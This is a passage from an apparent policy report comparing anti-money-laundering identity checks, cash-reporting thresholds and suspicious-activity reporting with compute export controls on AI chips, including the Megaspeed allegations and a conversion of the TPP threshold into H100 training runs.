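A consultant with obvious signs of corruption was as likely to be offered an anonymous company as a consultant from Norway. The terrorism version reduced such offers, mostly because fewer firms replied. In each of the first three rows, roughly a third of the firms that replied asked for certified identification. AML rules call for a "risk-based approach", in which riskier customers face closer checks, but these firms either didn't reply to a worrying customer or treated the customer much like any other.

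It is hard to tell why firms didn't reply. When Findley and colleagues later asked the firms that had never answered whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that email too, so most of the non-response had nothing to do with risk. But because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the extra 9 to 13 percentage points of non-response in the corruption and terrorism rows probably reflect caution.

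American firms replied less often than firms elsewhere, but 41.5 percent of those that replied required no identification, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only ten American replies asked for certified documents. Mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced the disclosure rules reduced the share of emails that drew an offer of an anonymous company from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, whereas warnings about FATF had no significant effect on such offers abroad. The journal version, *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2015), concludes that only the terrorism risk and the mention of the IRS reduced these offers. This suggests that firms respond to a regulator when they expect it to contact them.

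Firms in tax havens were stricter about identification than firms elsewhere, which surprised many people who associate tax havens with secrecy. A client would have had to approach an average of 25.2 firms in tax havens to get one offer of a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and only 7.8 in rich ones. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, looked at emails from low-risk consultants to 1,639 firms. In tax havens, 36.5 percent of the emails led to a request for certified identification, against about 13 percent in the rich countries of the OECD and 9.6 percent in developing countries. A likely reason is that tax havens depend on this business and would suffer badly if FATF blacklisted them.

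A country's laws were a poor guide to what its firms did. Allred and colleagues compared their results with FATF's ratings of each country on three relevant standards. Two of the ratings did not significantly predict how firms behaved, and the third explained less than 4 percent of the variation. But several countries that regulate incorporation firms had near-perfect records in *Global Shell Games*, so checks can work where a government supervises the firms that carry them out.

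A second round in 2020 and 2021 found that a decade of stricter ownership laws had no visible effect on how easily a client could get an anonymous company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails leading to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds did not cover the same firms, so the apparent decline in checks may mean little.

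All these results come from researchers who asked for offers but did not go on to buy companies, so a firm might have demanded more documents later. But in an earlier study, Sharman pursued 45 firms to the final step and bought three companies. None of the firms changed its requirements along the way.

### The same test on banks

Banks have more to lose than incorporation firms, because regulators inspect them and can fine them heavily. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe a similar experiment on about 5,000 banks. This time they set up real companies and sent 15,563 emails asking to open business accounts. They varied the risk mainly by changing the country of incorporation, using Australia and New Zealand as the baseline, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption risk, and Pakistan for terrorism risk. They also varied how much recent business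 each company reported, from $500,000 to $30 million.

Banks answered 22.7 percent of the emails. They were more likely to refuse or ignore the Pakistani entities and any client who demanded secrecy, but the other risk signals made little difference. The amount of business made no significant difference either. A bank that knowingly took risks for profit would presumably have favored the richer clients, so greed does not explain the pattern well. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), suggests that banks follow habits and standard procedures that leave little room for judging each customer.

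About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that they had to be the company owner's. The researcher's assistant, who represented the company but did not own it, could apparently have sent their own passport. Criminals can exploit this gap by hiring a nominee, a professional stand-in who may serve as director of hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. Findley and colleagues point out that it is easy to make a routine of asking for a passport but harder to do so for establishing ownership, because people can own a company in many ways.

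The experiment is weaker evidence about a bank's KYC process as a whole, because it tested only how banks answered a first email from a stranger. A bank might check a customer much more carefully before opening an account. About three-quarters of the banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless test email, so the results come from the minority that deal with foreign customers by email.

### The rise and fall of the US ownership register

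A government could collect owners' names itself instead of relying on banks and incorporation firms. Congress tried this in the Corporate Transparency Act, part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Most US states and tribes do not ask who owns a company when someone sets it up, so the act required companies to give FinCEN much the same details about their beneficial owners as the sisters gave their bank, and to report certain changes.

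According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), FinCEN opened the register in January 2024 and gave existing companies until January 1, 2025 to file. The public had no access, unlike with the European registers that were public until the EU's highest court restricted access in 2022. Law enforcement agencies could apply for access, and banks were eventually to get it with the customer's consent.

Four weeks before the deadline, a federal court in Texas blocked the act in *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland*. Another Texas court suspended FinCEN's reporting rule in January 2025 in *Smith v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. The Supreme Court soon allowed enforcement to resume in the first case, and the second court then lifted its suspension. FinCEN still extended the deadlines. In March 2025 it exempted all US companies and US owners, which cut the number of companies covered from about 32.5 million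 to about 124,000. Later that year, an appeals court reversed an Alabama ruling against the act.

A final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. According to Morrison Foerster, only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they do not have to name American owners. Litigation delayed the register, but the Treasury ended it for domestic companies.

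Supporters of the register could point to the American results in the shell-company experiments. An investigator can't get a client's name from an incorporation firm that never collected it. With a complete register, the investigator could have looked up the company and found a name within minutes. Banks could have compared the customer's own statement with the register. Sanneh (2026) notes in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped the database would help with their customer checks.

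But a register also depends on people telling the truth. Britain's public register did not require proof, and Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Someone willing to lie to a bank may be just as willing to lie on a register. A false entry can still help prosecutors, who may find it easier to prove the lie than the laundering. But to get that benefit, the United States would have had to collect personal data on the owners of some 32.5 million companies, most of them presumably law-abiding.

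Data on how often agencies used the register might have helped settle the argument. In a pilot program, FinCEN gave access to six federal agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration. GAO found that their monthly searches rose from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and generally stayed low through March 2026. The Postal Inspection Service and the IRS's criminal investigators gave up their access in mid-2025, and the FBI let its agreement expire in February 2026.

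FinCEN blamed the lawsuits, the changes to the program and the March 2025 exemption. These are good reasons for the low numbers from 2025 onward, but they do not explain the October drop very well, because the first of the Texas orders came in December. The agencies may have finished trying out a new tool. They may also have found too little in it, since most companies had until January 2025 to file, and an investigator who searched for a company in the fall of 2024 could easily find nothing.

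By a rough comparison, the register was still only about half full in March 2026. It held 16.4 million reports, about 15,000 of them from foreign companies. FinCEN had started to process requests from 22 more federal agencies, but had completed only one new agreement, with an office inside the Treasury. The low use counts somewhat against the register, but nobody had the chance to test a complete one. Its suitability would therefore be unproven in a proportionality test, and a court would have very little to weigh against the burden on companies.

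### Finding a compute customer's parent company

Egan and Heim had hoped this register would help against shell companies, but compute providers can no longer count on it. A foreign developer could set up a Delaware subsidiary to rent compute from an American cloud, and the subsidiary would not have to report its owners. The reports still required from foreign companies would not help with most overseas data centers either, because those centers' customers do not need to register in the United States.

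The November 2026 export rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. For a well-known group, this is easier to establish than who owns the customer, which is what banks have to find out, because the group's annual report will usually give the location. A seller can know that Alibaba or Tencent has its headquarters in China without identifying every shareholder.

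The question is much harder to answer if the customer is a private company in Malaysia that belongs to another private company in the British Virgin Islands. The seller then needs ownership records for every company in the chain, and a nominee shareholder at any point can hide the real parent. Even a correct answer may not identify the user, because a company with no Chinese owner can rent compute and pass it on to a Chinese client.

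Large compute contracts should make these checks more affordable. The banks in GAO's sample spent about $15 on each new account, which does not pay for much investigation. If a provider spent $100,000 tracing the owners of a customer with a $50 million contract, the check would add 0.2 percent to the price. The provider could ask for certified records of the whole ownership chain, interview the directors and visit the offices. A buyer of that size will often have lenders, employees and suppliers who can confirm parts of its story, whereas a new shell company has none.

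The same contract also gives the seller a reason not to check the buyer too closely. In the shell-company experiment, the offer of an extra payment reduced requests for certified identification from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of emails. The bank experiment found no such effect from larger customers, so the evidence on money is mixed, and neither experiment involved a sale anywhere near $50 million. A rich buyer can also afford good lawyers, nominees and several layers of companies.

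A regulator could find out which effect is stronger by adapting the researchers' method, posing as a buyer with a suspicious ownership chain and recording which sellers ask about it. Such tests would be fairly cheap in a market with few large sellers, and the effect of mentioning the IRS suggests that firms would take the possibility of being tested seriously. However, posing as a buyer of thousands of chips would require a much more convincing history than posing as a consultant with an email address.

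### The Megaspeed allegations

Even a large and visible customer can be hard to assess. One example is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. US authorities allege, but have not proven, that it diverted advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, and Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country was continuing its own investigation (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export control violations (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

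Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and takes export control laws seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance independently, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

A basic identity check on Megaspeed would not have been difficult, because it was a registered company with an office that officials could visit. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International, so a thorough check would also have had to cover that name. But the main US allegation is about where the chips went. Registration papers could not have settled that, and a complete list of shareholders would have been at most a clue.

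The dates also suggest how slowly the facts can emerge. US officials say they began investigating in 2024 and carried out an in-person check with Singaporean law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They also say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Megaspeed therefore remained a customer for at least five months after the investigation began, although Nvidia may not have known about the investigation. The blacklisting came 17 months after the sales stopped.

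Knowing Megaspeed's name was not enough to establish whether it was diverting chips. If the allegations are true, a large customer with a public identity diverted chips despite the attention its size attracted. If they are false, the company has spent two years under investigation and been blacklisted without having done what the US authorities allege.

Megaspeed is a single company that attracted suspicion, so its case cannot show how checks work on large customers in general, and most such customers may be easy to clear. Its size made some further checks practical. Officials could visit the company, and a law firm could set out to count its chips, whereas no bank could inspect the affairs of every restaurant that opens an account. For compute, these later checks on where the chips are and who is using them may be more useful than collecting more identity documents from directors.

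## Threshold reports: how a fixed trigger ages

A bank that knows its customers still has to decide which of their transactions to report. The simplest rule is to report any above a fixed amount. In the United States, a bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for a cash deposit of more than $10,000. Nobody has to judge whether the customer is suspicious, software can do most of the work, and an examiner can easily check that the bank complied. But a fixed amount becomes outdated as prices and habits change.

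### How many reports investigators open

For its December 2024 study of CTRs, GAO analyzed FinCEN's data on the reports financial institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and on how often law enforcement agencies accessed them. It also surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access (197 replied) and interviewed investigators, privacy groups, and 13 banks and credit unions.

Agencies accessed about 9 million of the roughly 167 million CTRs from those ten years, or 5.4 percent, through FinCEN's portal. GAO also counted access through agencies' own systems, but only for fiscal year 2023, and found that agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year. The true share for the decade is probably somewhat above 5.4 percent, because that figure leaves out the agencies' own systems.

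The share of reports that agencies access rises only slightly as the reports age. Agencies accessed 5.7 percent of reports through the portal within three years of filing and 6.6 percent within five. By the end of fiscal year 2023, they had accessed 7.6 percent of the reports from fiscal year 2014.

These counts are rough. One agency's system records an access whenever a page that includes a CTR loads, even if nobody reads the report. But the portal records nothing when an investigator reads only the summary on the search screen.

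Inflation has probably increased the number of CTRs. The $10,000 threshold of 1972 would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023. Better software for adding up a customer's transactions may explain part of this increase, while the shift from cash to cards worked in the opposite direction.

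A much smaller increase would also cut filings sharply, because so many transactions are just above the threshold. A threshold of $20,000 would have reduced them by 65 percent in fiscal year 2023. According to an earlier FinCEN analysis cited in GAO's 2020 report, doubling the thresholds for CTRs and suspicious activity reports (SARs) would have led banks to file 65 percent fewer CTRs in 2018 but only 21 percent fewer SARs. The SAR threshold is generally $5,000.

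A $20,000 threshold would have removed most of the CTRs that investigators opened in fiscal year 2023, along with most of those they did not open. The amount is a poor guide to which reports investigators will want, because agencies accessed about 3.4 percent of CTRs for more than $50,000 that year and about 2.2 percent of smaller ones.

The type of business is a better guide. Agencies accessed nearly 10 percent of recent CTRs from money services businesses, but less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. The rate was 1.6 percent for reports involving restaurants and bars, and 1.5 percent for those involving gas stations. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions. GAO's figures support wider exemptions more strongly than a higher threshold. Officials from three federal investigative agencies supported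 exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants. The two sisters' restaurant might qualify after a few years, and investigators would rarely need its reports.

### The case for keeping unread reports

Investigators cannot know in advance which suspects they will need to look up in CTRs, so most of the entries in any such database go unread. On this view, investigators value being able to find a report if they ever need one, so a low access rate is not evidence of waste.

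An estimated 76 percent of agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and 52 percent thought a lower one would help them. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that FinCEN could raise the threshold without making CTRs less valuable. Some officials said that CTRs can contain facts missing from other sources. For instance, a CTR may name the person who carried a company's cash to the bank, while the bank's ordinary records may not. An official at one agency found it useful even when a search turned up no CTRs from a bank, because that can be a sign of a weak compliance program.

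An unread report may also deter crime. A trafficker who expects a large deposit to leave a permanent record may keep the money out of banks, which makes it harder to use. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the rule and change their behavior to avoid it. Deterrence is plausible, but FinCEN's data don't include deposits that were never made, and GAO had no measure of how many there were.

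The survey also asked agencies what they could have used in place of CTRs. Most said SARs, and 91 percent said bank records. But only 51 percent said bank records would have been similarly efficient, probably because an investigator must first know which bank to ask. About three-quarters of agencies called the account information in CTRs very important.

FinCEN's 314(a) program offers a less intrusive way to find a suspect's accounts. An agency investigating terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect, so the government doesn't first have to collect data on everyone else who handles a lot of cash. However, only 25 percent of agencies said the program could have replaced CTRs with similar efficiency, and another 41 percent said it could have replaced them less efficiently.

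For a proportionality test, these answers show that CTRs are convenient and occasionally hard to replace, but not that $10,000 is the right threshold. A report on a $500 deposit might also prove useful one day, so the argument from possible future use would support any threshold, however low.

### Why the threshold has not moved

The Treasury has kept the threshold at $10,000, but inflation cut its real value by 86 percent between 1972 and 2023, to about $1,370 in 1972 money. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in a comment letter to the banking regulators that $10,000 would once have bought two Corvettes. He adds that the Supreme Court approved the reports on the understanding that they covered "abnormally large" transactions, and that nobody has produced data showing that $10,000 is the best figure for catching criminals.

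FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendations in 2024 and said it would address them in the reviews Congress had already ordered. In June 2026, House Republicans wrote to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, asking for higher CTR and SAR thresholds, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Gacki told lawmakers the next month that senior Treasury officials might raise them, but FinCEN's related proposed rule did not include the change, Roland reported.

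FinCEN has been much quicker to change thresholds that expire. Its temporary orders for money services businesses near the southwest border once required reports on cash transactions above $200, and a later order raised that to $1,000 (PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*). The version that took effect in September 2025 ran for six months (PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules*), so FinCEN had to decide whether to renew it and on what terms. In September 2026 it was again requiring such reports from certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). Expiry may not be the only reason for the changes, since cash reporting orders have also led to lawsuits, and a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against one of them (Papers, Please!, *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash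 transaction reporting order*, 2026).

Regulators had a different result when they openly tried to lower a permanent threshold. Since 1995, institutions have had to keep customer information on money transfers of $3,000 or more, and a companion rule, the Travel Rule, requires them to pass that information to the next institution in the payment. Neither rule requires a report to the government, but investigators can ask for the records later. In *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information* (2020), FinCEN and the Federal Reserve Board proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States and clarifying that both rules covered cryptocurrency.

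FinCEN's reason was that criminals were increasingly moving money in small amounts, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (蕃新聞, 2026). Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, objected that the change would expose many ordinary people's everyday payments to surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously considered the harm to privacy.

The agencies withdrew the plan in November 2026, six years after proposing it. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters feared that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and make it harder to send money to family abroad, or push senders toward less supervised services. Others argued for raising the $3,000 figure because of inflation. The agencies said they withdrew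 the plan because of the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and the law. A similar proposal would need a new round of public comments.

The $250 plan would have cut a threshold by 92 percent, only a little more than inflation has cut the real value of the cash threshold. The agencies had to defend their plan in public and eventually gave it up, while inflation lowered the cash threshold gradually, without anyone having to propose it.

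### Structuring and the duty to add up

People who know a fixed threshold can also avoid a report by structuring, which means splitting a large sum into smaller transactions spread over several days, branches or helpers. The Treasury responded with the aggregation rules of 1987, which require a bank to add up a business day's cash transactions if it knows they are by or for the same person. The bank must include cash from ATMs and some cash that armored cars deliver.

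Aggregation leads banks to collect data on transactions far below the threshold. A bank that may have to add up a morning deposit and an afternoon deposit needs to know who made the first one, even though it was too small to report. One large bank told GAO that it therefore collects details on the person at the counter from $500 upward. Banks interpret the same rule differently, and some collect these details for every cash transaction, while three large banks do not collect them below $10,000.

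Combining transactions in one report can also make the report harder to use. A CTR can cover so many branches and people that it lists hundreds of parties, and one bank described reports with more than 750. Investigators told GAO that such reports are difficult to interpret and may mix unrelated transactions. Yet agencies accessed 52 percent of CTRs with more than 50 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with about 2 percent of all CTRs. GAO says this is probably because a report with more names matches more searches. Access rates are therefore an imperfect measure of usefulness, since some of the reports that investigators open most often are among the hardest to interpret.

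The threshold also leads some customers to act in ways that look suspicious. Bank staff told GAO that some customers who dislike giving personal details cancel a large transaction or split it up. If they split it, the bank may have to file an SAR, which contains more personal information than the CTR would have. FinCEN counted more than 500,000 structuring SARs in 2023 for transactions below the threshold. A higher threshold would probably reduce that number, although people could still split transactions to stay below it.

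### Converting the chip threshold into training runs

The November 2026 export rule on overseas data centers also has a fixed trigger, which Morrison Foerster described as 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia rates its H100, which many developers used to train models in 2023 and 2024, at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that works only when many of the numbers are zero. Multiplying 1,979 by the eight bits gives 15,832 TPP per chip, so a data center crosses the threshold with its 758th H100.

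The amount of training those chips can do depends on the length of the numbers they process. An H100 performs half as many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on sixteen-bit numbers as on eight-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. Chips also spend much of a training run waiting for data, so the first two rows of the table assume that they achieve 40 percent of their rated speed.

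| 758 H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Share of 10^26 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit numbers, 40 percent of rated speed | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 percent | 10.6 years |
| Eight-bit numbers, 40 percent of rated speed | 4.7 × 10^24 | 4.7 percent | 5.3 years |
| Eight-bit numbers, full rated speed | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12 percent | 2.1 years |

The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal set its trigger at 10^26 operations. On the 40 percent assumption, a developer would need about 16,000 to 32,000 H100s to reach that within 90 days. The export rule therefore applies at a scale 20 to 40 times smaller, which is still a lot of compute. Even in the slowest case in the table, 758 H100s could do in 90 days seven times the computation that OpenAI reported using to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020 (about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP).

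The TPP threshold measures how fast the chips can work, so a customer who stays just below 12,000,000 can run them for years without crossing it. The FLOP threshold measures the total work done, so a developer could use 100,000 H100s for two weeks and still be below 10^26. The cash rule falls between the two because it applies to a total that resets every day.

The compute equivalent of structuring would take a different form under each measure. A developer could not evade a TPP threshold by dividing a project over time, but might by dividing it among unconnected data centers. Under a FLOP threshold, a developer might try to pass off one long training run as several short ones. The regulator would have to define what counts as a single run, just as the Treasury had to define a business day.

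Compute providers, like the bank, would have to decide at what level to start collecting information, because they may not know where a small customer's parent company is headquartered. The bank that starts at $500 collects details at a twentieth of the reporting threshold. For a data center, a twentieth of 12,000,000 TPP is about 38 H100s, which a university laboratory or a modest startup might rent.

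### A compute threshold ages in two directions

As with cash, a fixed compute threshold will cover more ordinary customers over time, because chips keep getting faster and it takes fewer of them to cross it. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit but only 334 of Nvidia's later B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. The export rule also appears to add together the computing power rented by all of a data center's customers from the countries concerned. If 100 Chinese companies each rented eight H100s to run customer-service chatbots, the data center would need a license even though none of them was close to training a leading model.

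This could happen much faster with compute than it did with cash. Inflation took 51 years to multiply prices by 7.3. Egan and Heim wrote that training compute doubles every six to twelve months, and at that rate the same increase takes about 17 to 34 months. Ordinary customers' use may grow more slowly, but even if it doubled only every three years, it would increase by the same factor in under nine years.

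Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers can later train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years. In roughly four and a half to five and a half years, a developer could train a model this capable in 90 days on 758 H100s.

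A developer may fall below a compute threshold simply by using better methods, without trying to evade it, whereas a person who structures deposits must work to hide a large sum. Cash reporting has only a mild version of this problem, which arises as criminals find ways to move money without cash.

The Treasury could correct most of the drift in the cash threshold by linking it to consumer prices, but the two kinds of aging call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. Raising it would spare ordinary customers but let more capable models go unreported, and lowering it would do the reverse. A regulator can reduce this conflict by exempting low-risk uses, as the export rule does for commercial recommender systems. GAO's figures on restaurants and money services businesses suggest that sorting customers by type can work better than changing the threshold. But compute customers are harder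 to sort, because a provider often cannot see what they are doing with the chips.

The low access rates for CTRs are weak evidence about a compute-reporting scheme in its early years, when only a few developers are above the threshold and officials can read every report and follow up with questions. The rates become more relevant if the threshold stays the same and the number of reports grows into the thousands. A regulator could check whether reports are going unread by recording from the start which ones its staff open and what they do next. FinCEN has data on access to CTRs, but GAO found that it does not use those data to measure how useful the reports are.

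The Treasury missed its deadline for reviewing the CTR threshold by more than two years, which suggests that the regular reviews Egan and Heim wanted would be a weak safeguard. An expiry date would be stronger. If a compute threshold lapsed after a year unless renewed, the regulator would have to look at whom it covered and which models it missed before keeping it.

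## Suspicion reports: why firms report too much

Software can prepare a cash report, but a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires somebody at the bank to form an opinion. The analyst who opened a file on the two sisters' restaurant after its run of deposits just under $10,000 thinks the sisters are probably honest. Filing a SAR would take an hour or two, and no regulator would punish the bank for reporting innocent customers. But if the analyst closes the file and the sisters turn out to be laundering drug money, the bank could face a large fine, so the safe choice is to file.

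Regulators call this "defensive filing". In *Remarks of William J. Fox*, FinCEN's director at the time defined it as reporting activity "that really is not suspicious" and said everyone knew it was happening. Bank examiners add to the pressure to file. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, but tells examiners to review individual decisions on whether to file. Some banks therefore record their reasons each time they decide not to file, which takes up part of the time they save. According to PYMNTS, FinCEN said in October 2025 that banks did not have to record these reasons. It also said they did not have to do a separate manual review of an account after filing a SAR on it, though many had come to believe they did.

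### How many reports banks file

Financial institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, which was still a record and 8 percent more than in 2024. The two periods differ by only three months, which can hardly explain a gap of 700,000 reports, so the two series should not be mixed. A few large firms file many of the reports, with ten filers accounting for about 45 percent of the total in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

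Rising numbers of reports do not prove that banks report too much, because crime may also have grown and Congress has required more kinds of firm to report. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that filings after the USA PATRIOT Act were 55 percent above their earlier trend, but the Act both raised penalties and extended the reporting duty to more firms.

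Estimates of how many alerts lead to SARs, and how many SARs lead to follow-up, come mostly from the industry. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members and reported in 2018 that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 SARs. That is about 4 SARs per 100 alerts, in line with McKenzie's rough figure. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to any follow-up from law enforcement. At those rates, 10,000 alerts would produce about 400 SARs and 16 follow-ups.

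The follow-up figure understates how much investigators use SARs, because they can read a SAR without contacting the bank. It is also a poor measure of the share of investigations that begin with a report. At the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division, that share was 11.7 percent in fiscal year 2025, counting all types of BSA report.

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

Useless reports waste a bank's time and can also make the useful ones less informative. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) worked out mathematically when this happens.

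The model has a bank, a government and a transaction, which is laundering with probability α. The bank pays a monitoring cost *m* to receive a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low, and is correct with probability δ, which is more than one half. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, at a cost *c*. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal behind it. It chooses how hard to investigate, and its effort *I* is the probability that it discovers the truth. If it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine *F*. There is no fine for reporting an honest customer.

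Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is correct 90 percent of the time. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and for 90 of the 900 honest ones, so a high signal means a 50 percent chance of laundering. Of the 820 transactions with a low signal, 10 are laundering, or about 1.2 percent.

If the bank reports only the high signals, the government knows where to look. In the model, the government's best policy is to investigate in proportion to the chance of laundering. If it has a 50 percent chance of discovering the truth about a reported transaction and a 1.2 percent chance for an unreported one, it will catch about 45 of the 100 launderers.

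Now consider the bank's decision about a transaction with a low signal. It will report if the cost of doing so is less than the fine it can expect for staying silent:

*c* < (probability of laundering) × *I* × *F*

If a report costs $100, the bank will report all 1,000 transactions once the fine exceeds about $672,000, because 1.2 percent of 1.2 percent of that sum is about $100. The government then learns nothing from a report, since every transaction comes with one, and the chance of laundering is 10 percent for each. It investigates them all lightly and catches about 10 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing. Part of the drop occurs because the government spends less on investigation, which is less worthwhile when it cannot tell where to look. But even if it spent as much as before, it would catch only about 21.

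A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $5 per transaction, the bank will not monitor unless the fine is at least about $21,000. As the fine rises from zero, the number of launderers caught rises and later falls back to where it began. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in tax economics that a high enough tax rate reduces revenue. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and all those reports.

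One counterintuitive result is that the government should lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm gives the government reason to investigate more, and a bank that expects more investigation will be more afraid of any given fine. Lowering the fine keeps the bank from reporting everything. By this argument, Congress may have been wrong to raise penalties after the September 11 attacks.

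Takáts also proposed a safe harbor that would exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for a time, and he proposed charging banks a fee for each report. The fee would make banks think harder before filing, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Cheaper reporting has the opposite effect. In *AI-driven SARs*, Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance tools, expects AI agents to cause a surge in SARs and more noise for investigators.

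The model depends heavily on the assumption that a report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. A real SAR includes a written narrative, which investigators say is the most valuable part. Maisha Horton, a senior agent in the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division, told the law firm that published Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026) that reports that "tell a story" have the most impact. Merely stating that the bank suspects money laundering helps little. Good narratives reduce the damage from weak reports, but somebody still has to read them, and Horton said that important reports don't stand out when every report is treated as important. Her agency downloads thousands of SARs a month in large districts and has to sort through them quickly.

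The damage also depends on how investigators use the database. Every useless report takes time from an agent who reads new reports to find suspects. An agent who already has a suspect and searches for the name loses very little, and may even benefit from a report that a bank filed out of caution. Takáts's model fits the first use much better than the second.

### Evidence for and against the model

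Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution orders for money laundering offenses rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

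The pattern fits the model, but it is based on a handful of national totals, and prosecutors could have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as staff moving to terrorism cases after 2001. Takáts called the evidence "scattered" and offered the policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

A more careful study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), covered 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which regulators inspected 325. It compared each inspected bank's reports before and after the inspection with those of similar uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file about 18 percent more reports. To check the quality of the extra reports, the study used risk ratings from the Italian authority that receives them. Low-risk and high-risk reports increased to a similar extent, and the share of high-risk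 reports did not change significantly.

If the banks had only been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been weak. But the finding does not refute Takáts, who also predicts that pressure improves reporting when it starts from a low level. That may have been the case in Italy, where the typical bank in the sample filed only two reports a quarter. The effect came almost entirely from inspections that ended in disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a fine. The study did not separate these, so it cannot show what very large fines would do.

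Another Italian study, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), concluded instead that banks began to report on weaker evidence after 2009, when Italy stopped giving them fixed criteria and asked them to judge the risk themselves. The authority dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analyzed in 2008, 20.7 percent in 2009 and 13.1 percent in 2010. The rate fell to 4 percent in 2011, which the researchers attribute to a new computer system at the authority.

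This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers could not observe how much evidence each bank required before reporting, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes. If reports grew faster than recorded crime, banks would have appeared to require less evidence, even if they had become better at spotting laundering. The dismissal rates are more direct evidence, but they show a problem that lasted about two years and may have come partly from banks learning a new system.

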